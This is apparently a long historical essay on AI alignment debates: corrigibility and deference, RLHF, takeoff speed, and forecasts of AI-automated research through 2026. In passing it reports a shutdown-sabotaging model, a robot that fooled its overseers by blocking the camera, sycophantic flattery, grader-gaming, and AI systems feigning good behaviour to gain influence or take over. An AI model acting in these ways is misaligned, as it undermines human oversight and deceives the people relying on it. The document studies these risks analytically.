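The scheme doesn't require a finished theory of human values, but the assistant must keep deferring to people on whatever it doesn't understand. Wei Dai asked which people it would defer to. Christiano answered that the trainers would get the system to do what they wanted, and users would trust the trainers to serve them. Wei Dai objected that users can't check this when the trainers and their AI are vastly more capable than they are. Users might fear bad trades or outright theft, and would be tempted by an AI that promised to serve its owner directly, even if that AI was less safe.

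They also disagreed about whether deference is easy to learn. Christiano imagined an employee who is terrible at philosophy but thinks a hundred times faster than the employer. He saw no reason why this employee would fail to understand how to defer on philosophical questions. Wei Dai asked how the employee would recognise a philosophical question, since most people have little idea that they should be uncertain about ethics or about how to make decisions.

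In his hardest case, another person's AI proposes merging with the user's AI. The user's AI finds no obvious flaw in the proposal but can't tell whether the terms are fair. It asks the user for guidance, warns that every second of delay weakens the user's bargaining position, and advises against reading the arguments directly because a superhuman persuader wrote them. The user is in serious trouble even though the AI defers perfectly.

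Christiano developed his side in "Corrigibility" (2017), where he argued that deference tends to reinforce itself. An AI that roughly wants to do what its user would approve of will also want to correct its mistakes about what that is, because the user would approve of the correction. He concluded that a design only has to start close enough to this goal. In 2018 he defined an aligned AI as one that is *trying* to do what its operator wants. On this definition the merger offer is a problem of competence or politics, and an aligned AI helps with it as well as it can. This is a fair way to divide the work, but it leaves Wei Dai's problem to others.

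Training has since produced systems that usually defer to people. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when Palisade Research explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction. Current models can also identify familiar philosophical problems better than most people, so Wei Dai's question is now about problems nobody has identified yet, which are hard to test a model on. His worry about users came true in a mild form. Companies decide how far their models obey users, and some people prefer models they can download and strip of their safety training.

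### MIRI's machine learning agenda

In May 2016 MIRI announced that about half its research team would spend most of their time on systems resembling current machine learning. Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch set out the plan that July in "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which describes eight research problems. One was how a system could detect that its training data don't settle a question and ask a person about it, which is close to what Wei Dai had asked. Another, taken from Christiano, was how people can oversee a system that knows more than they do. For instance, a judge of short stories can't reward originality if the system has plagiarised from a book the judge has never read.

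Their work on *mild optimization* addressed the problem that Yudkowsky had illustrated with Go. A system that looks for the very best plan is likely to find a strange one. Taylor had proposed a *quantilizer*, which ranks the things a person might plausibly do and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. The method comes with a guarantee:

$$\text{expected harm} \leq \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm from ordinary human behaviour}$$

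If people doing a job cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer that picks from the best 10% of their attempts causes one at most once in 1,000. The guarantee doesn't require a list of possible disasters, but it weakens as the system becomes more selective, and it doesn't help with tasks that no person could do.

MIRI's interest in this agenda didn't last. In 2018 it announced new research directions that it would mostly keep secret, and in 2020 it reported that they had largely failed. Meanwhile, AI labs had taken up Christiano's approach.

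### Learning from human preferences

Christiano joined OpenAI, and in 2017 he, Leike, Amodei, Legg and two others published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". It deals with tasks for which nobody can write down a reward. A person watches two clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and says which is better. A network $\hat r$ learns to assign a reward to each moment so that its totals explain these choices:

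$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{t} \hat r(\text{moment } t \text{ of clip } i)$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the network predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. If the person chooses the second clip, training lowers the first total and raises the second. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn the predicted reward, and people compare more clips as the agent's behaviour changes.

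A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. In the Atari racing game Enduro, training on people's choices worked better than training on the real score, because people gave the agent credit for nearly overtaking a car. But a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. This was a very simple form of the oversight problem from MIRI's agenda, because the people overseeing the robot knew less than they needed to.

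In 2022 OpenAI used the same basic method, with people ranking written answers, to train a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed later that year. The training also rewards pleasing people, which is different from deferring to them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model flattered users and praised their bad ideas. One cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

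### How they now judge their forecasts

In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky said that neural networks had gone further than he expected. A longtime LessWrong member wrote the same year that nearly everyone on the site who had looked at networks, the writer included, had made the same mistake about timing. In 2008 even an enthusiast could show nothing better than a program that read handwritten digits. The member excepted Shane Legg, who had expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, but pointed out that Legg was partly relying on discoveries in neuroscience that modern systems hardly use.

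Cannell's company, Vast.ai, marked the tenth anniversary of his post with *A Decade Later* (2025), which presents the progress since then as validating the post. The company isn't neutral, because it rents out computing power for AI, but it has a good case on the power of general learning.

MIRI has given up on solving the technical problem in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and therefore can't choose what goals the systems end up with. They call for an international ban on building superintelligence. Two months later, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty that would limit the computing power developers may use for training. Yudkowsky always thought that people would need to understand an AI's goals to trust it, but he now expects them to build it without that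 understanding.

Wei Dai still worries about problems that people fail to recognise. In November 2025 he argued that companies won't release an AI while they can see an obvious safety problem, so solving the obvious problems may lead them to release systems sooner, with less visible problems still unsolved.

Christiano defended his work on training from human feedback in a 2023 essay. He had expected simple versions of it to fail eventually, because people can't always evaluate what a capable system does, but thought researchers needed a basic method before they could study the harder problems. That year he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He had described how one might happen in "What failure looks like" (2019). Training rewards systems for what people can measure, which is not always what people want, and some systems may learn to behave well only because it gains them influence.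 The fast employee in his 2016 example could fully understand what the employer wants and still care only about the performance review.

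## The idea of a fast takeoff and its later history

An AI that optimizes only for its evaluators' ratings becomes much more dangerous if its abilities can surpass theirs within days. Yudkowsky and others on SL4 took the possibility of such rapid improvement very seriously. Most AGI builders also expected rapid progress, but over years or decades, which would leave time to notice and fix mistakes.

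### How a seed AI would take off

In the scenario Yudkowsky described to SL4, programmers build a *seed AI*, a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code, rather than building a superhuman mind directly. At first it programs worse than its makers, who do most of the work. As it improves, it takes over more of that work, which starts the feedback loop that I. J. Good described. None of this has to wait for new hardware, so later rounds of improvement could be very quick.

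A fast takeoff needs more than one round of self-improvement. An optimising compiler, which translates programs into efficient machine code, can translate itself into a faster version. But the faster version makes the same translations, so a second pass gains nothing. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO got further around 1980. It worked from rules of thumb, some of which could modify other rules, and it designed a fleet that won a national war-game tournament before it ran out of useful changes to make.

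A simple equation separates the cases:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{\,p}$$

Here $I$ is the AI's ability to do AI research, $c$ sets the initial speed, and $p$ describes how much extra ability helps in finding the next improvement. The table starts from $I = 1$ with $c$ at 1 per year.

| Exponent $p$ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months | Growth fades |
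| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | Infinite after a year |

Since nothing real becomes infinite, the last row means that growth speeds up until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, stops it.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. He argued that a process that feeds on itself should either peter out quickly or explode. Growth at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". One reader asked how he could expect a takeoff to last an hour or a day instead of six months while admitting that no mathematics would predict its course. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate how small a region an asteroid must pass through to hit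 Earth, even if one doesn't know the asteroid's exact path.

His reply works for the exponent, since a value of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but not for the speed. With $p$ at 1.1 and initial growth of 10% a year, the solution does go to infinity, but only after a century.

Yudkowsky also thought an AI would have a natural advantage at programming. He compared a person writing code to someone without a visual cortex painting a picture pixel by pixel, because people have no sense adapted to code. A reader answered that acquired skill matters more than a special sense. Language models learned to program mainly from examples and practice, which supports the reader's view.

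Another reader made the best forecast in the discussion, objecting that Yudkowsky was imagining a mind written mostly in code. This reader expected the code to be fairly short and already well optimised. The mind would be a vast collection of learned numbers, as in a neural network, and the AI might understand those numbers no better than people understand their own neurons. The AI could still build a better successor, but it would have to worry about whether the successor was friendly.

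### The debate with Robin Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on their shared blog in late 2008. Hanson accepted that AI could speed up growth enormously. Judging from earlier jumps in growth, he thought the next one might leave the world economy doubling about every month. But he doubted that one small project could outgrow everyone else combined.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated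 the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had left the most important part, the brains of the people using them, unchanged. Similarly, the cats that evolution produced can't change how evolution works, and scientists build on earlier science with much the same brains as the first farmers. Yudkowsky thought that the rare changes to the process that produces improvements, such as sexual reproduction and writing, had started new eras, and that an AI able to rewrite all its own methods of thinking would go much further.

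He considered the objection that each further gain might take exponentially more rewriting. He replied that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and their brains hadn't taken exponentially longer to reach each new level. But this is evidence about the evolution of brains, and evidence from industrial research is often less favourable to his argument. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later found that continuing to double chip density at a steady rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

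Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. The theory implies that human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson thought the three increases were similar in size. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. Hanson also thought knowledge now leaks so easily between competitors that the leader of the next revolution would struggle to keep a large advantage. Yudkowsky accepted leaks as a factor but put more weight on how quickly a project can turn its output into better tools for itself.

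Engelbart's team is a weak counterexample to the idea of a seed AI, because it couldn't improve or copy its members. But Hanson's point about leaks doesn't depend on that example, and it has held up very well.

### Goertzel and the AGI conferences

Goertzel accepted that an AGI might rewrite itself, and designed GOLEM to keep its goals stable if it did. In his October 2010 blog post "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", he objected to the conclusion Yudkowsky's institute drew, which he described as the claim that building advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race.

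Goertzel broke the institute's claim into steps: a mind chosen at random would be unlikely to care about people; human values are complicated and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might drift away from them; and a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people couldn't stop one. He largely accepted the first step but pointed out that nobody builds an AGI by choosing a mind at random. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had plainly matched a highly intelligent person. He expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual, so he thought researchers could learn about safety by studying early systems. He also complained that nobody at the institute had set out the whole argument rigorously.

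A survey of 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference gives some idea of what other AGI researchers thought. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel conducted it and published the results in 2011. The median date by which respondents gave even odds of an AI passing the Turing test was 2040, and for an AI surpassing people it was 2045. These medians may come from different people, so the median gap between the two milestones could differ from five years. Respondents disagreed strongly about the order of other milestones, such as matching a third-grade pupil and doing Nobel-quality science. They were volunteers at a conference for people who believed in AGI, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

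Müller and Bostrom's later poll asked directly about the speed of takeoff. Respondents were asked to assume that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then gave the probability that machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years. The table gives medians.

| Group | Replies | Even odds of human-level AI | Far superior within 2 years | Far superior within 30 years |
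|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2012 AGI conference | 72 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

People at the AGI conference were the most confident that machines would go far beyond human ability, but few expected this within two years of human-level AI. Even two years is much longer than the takeoffs that worried people on SL4. The conference attendees still gave, on average, a 24% chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the most-cited researchers.

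Goertzel returned to the argument in 2015, in a long review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He found that nearly all its main ideas had also appeared in Yudkowsky's writing, usually in blunter form. He granted that the case for existential risk had some logical foundation, but thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky often argued that a disaster was possible and then discussed it as if they had shown it to be likely. He also thought their worst cases depended on an AI that maximises reward. He preferred to see intelligence as open-ended development, in which a mind and its goals change together through contact with the world.

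Goertzel was right that a disaster can be possible without being likely. But a 24% risk would justify most of the precautions Bostrom wanted, so rejecting near-certainty matters less than Goertzel implied. The reward argument has also become less reassuring. Companies train their leading models with rewards, and some versions of o3 have responded more to their grader than to their developers. An AI whose goals develop freely avoids one danger, but nobody knows what those goals would become.

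### AlphaGo Zero as evidence

Yudkowsky had taken AlphaGo's first win over a professional as a sign that little time remained. Hanson replied in March 2016 that single products, such as a Go program, often improve in large jumps. He argued that an AGI would need a range of skills closer to that of a nation, and that nations grow steadily because they combine many small improvements. He challenged his opponents to collect data on software projects and show that AI was different.

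In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. A single network takes a position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of who will win. A tree search then looks ahead, and the share of its visits that each move receives, $\pi_a$, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. When the game ends, $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces

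$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The first term improves the network's predictions of the winner, and the second makes the network's first guesses more like the search's choices. Christiano likened this second step to ALBA. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol.

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that this result favoured his side. The program got stronger when DeepMind discarded the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. A single laboratory had built it with a simple design, without buying specialised parts from many other firms. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI rewriting itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such quick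 progress.

The three days make the program look faster than it was. Each move took about 0.4 seconds of search, and a game lasted roughly 200 moves. One machine would have needed about 12 years to play all those games, so DeepMind must have used more than a thousand at once. That was still extremely quick by human standards, but DeepMind achieved the speed partly by paying for so many machines.

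Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. In his experience, broadly useful software needs complicated combinations of such tools, and he saw no sign that AlphaGo Zero was the last one AGI would need. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said in 2019 that his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of large, lumpy innovations or evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains.

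A LessWrong reader who leaned towards Hanson suggested a good test, which was whether long-run data showed AI becoming more capable without becoming more complex. If it did, that would favour Yudkowsky. Language models later improved largely in this way. Their developers got new abilities mostly from more data, more computing power and better training, without making the network's design much more complicated.

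Yet the models became general by training on enormous amounts of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had learned from self-play without human games. Accumulated knowledge mattered as much as Hanson said, although a simple network could absorb it far more easily than he expected. The transformer was arguably the kind of large, lumpy innovation he had asked to see, but Google published it, so it gave no single company a lasting lead.

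AlphaGo also encouraged forecasts about when human-level AI would arrive. Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, argued that it was reasonably possible within 5 to 10 years, partly because deep networks already performed at about human level on the work of 70% of the human cortex. This argument was much too simple, since it treated a percentage of brain area as a percentage of the problem. He made a better argument about text, expecting that networks good enough at predicting the next word would write coherent stories and show common sense. He thought this might happen that same year, but it took about four years longer.

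### Christiano's "Takeoff speeds"

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, so his side of the argument became less relevant as machine learning advanced. Scott Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the "gradualist torch" passed to Paul Christiano, whose essay "Takeoff speeds" appeared in 2018.

Christiano gave the vague word "slow" a testable definition. A takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At the usual rate of about 3%, doubling takes more than two decades, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has. AI would also have transformed the economy before superintelligence arrived, so people who expect a slow takeoff should expect large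 effects sooner.

His main argument was that a slightly worse version of almost any technology comes first. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, companies will be using one that is mediocre at it, so progress will already have sped up.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the human brain, which is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's but produced science and cities. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, and that this ability improved very quickly once it began to matter for survival. AI developers want useful abilities from the start, so they should find easy improvements much sooner than evolution did. This is a good answer, though developers can also overlook something important for a while. For example, nobody did large-scale training of language models to reason at length until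 about 2024.

### Forecasts of automated research

Recent forecasts place Good's feedback loop inside an AI company. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a company whose AI systems take over first its programming and then the rest of its research. The scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

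The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has changed its dates often. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

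The largest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR had studied the pace of research at Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the study. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026:

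$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this figure of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. They point out that speeding up progress 1.7 times takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If progress depends equally on labour and computing, as $\sqrt{L \times C}$, and computing stays fixed, labour must rise to 2.9 times its original level to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

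All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their simpler projections put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend on one model, although most of the recent change depends on METR's study. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version. The 80% figure is an acknowledged guess.

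Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less convinced. In a debate with Kokotajlo, published as Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he says they disagree mainly about the *software-only singularity*. In that scenario, a company has a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, but better AI uses the chips more efficiently, which speeds up research on still better AI. The loop continues until the company makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

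The disagreement is about the exponent in the old growth equation. Suppose that each doubling of all the research effort so far doubles the efficiency of AI software $r$ times. Suppose also that research effort rises with efficiency to the power $a$. Then

$$p = 1 + a - \frac{1}{r}$$

If more efficient AI means proportionally more research, $a$ is 1. With $r$ at 2, $p$ is then 1.5, and each doubling takes only 71% as long as the one before. But if experiments use up the fixed supply of chips, $a$ may be closer to 0.5. At that value, $p$ drops to 1 and doublings stop getting faster. If $r$ is also 1, $p$ is 0.5 and each doubling takes longer than the one before. Nobody has measured $a$ or $r$ well for a laboratory with no human researchers, because no such laboratory exists.

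It is also uncertain whether today's weaknesses would persist once AI automates research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are less useful than they seem because they can't learn on the job as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel stands by that argument but still expects superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo expects such limitations to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. That may be right, but it assumes that AI can automate research on learning before it learns better itself.

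Christiano is also worried about the near future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, there will be an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. If that happened and the economy then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test, because no four-year doubling would have come first. His argument about mediocre versions has held up better than the test. Weak AI researchers came before strong ones, but companies used them for AI research before they had changed much of the economy.

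### What survived of the mechanism

The feedback loop is no longer hypothetical. In an early example from 2025, DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, had found a change that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Such a gain is far too small to sustain itself, but METR's estimate suggests that the combined effect of AI on research is now large.

No seed AI that reads and rewrites its own mind has appeared. Language models help write training code, run experiments and build their successors, much as the reader of *Hard Takeoff* expected in 2008. Training a leading model takes weeks or months and a huge number of chips, so a takeoff over a weekend on an ordinary computer now looks very unlikely. The steps could get shorter, since some improvements need no new training run. Even so, the fast scenarios of the AI Futures Project take months, which is at the slow end of what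 SL4 members would have called a hard takeoff.

Laboratories resemble UberTool in that they use their best tools on their own research before selling them. But they haven't pulled far ahead of their competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training methods for a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A software-only singularity could still turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, so Hanson's good record so far doesn't settle the question.

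The same reader's worry about successors is now a practical problem. Lifland and colleagues don't think companies are on course to align a superhuman AI researcher. An AI researcher with the wrong goals would be designing the training for the next model, and probably many of the tests people would use to check it.
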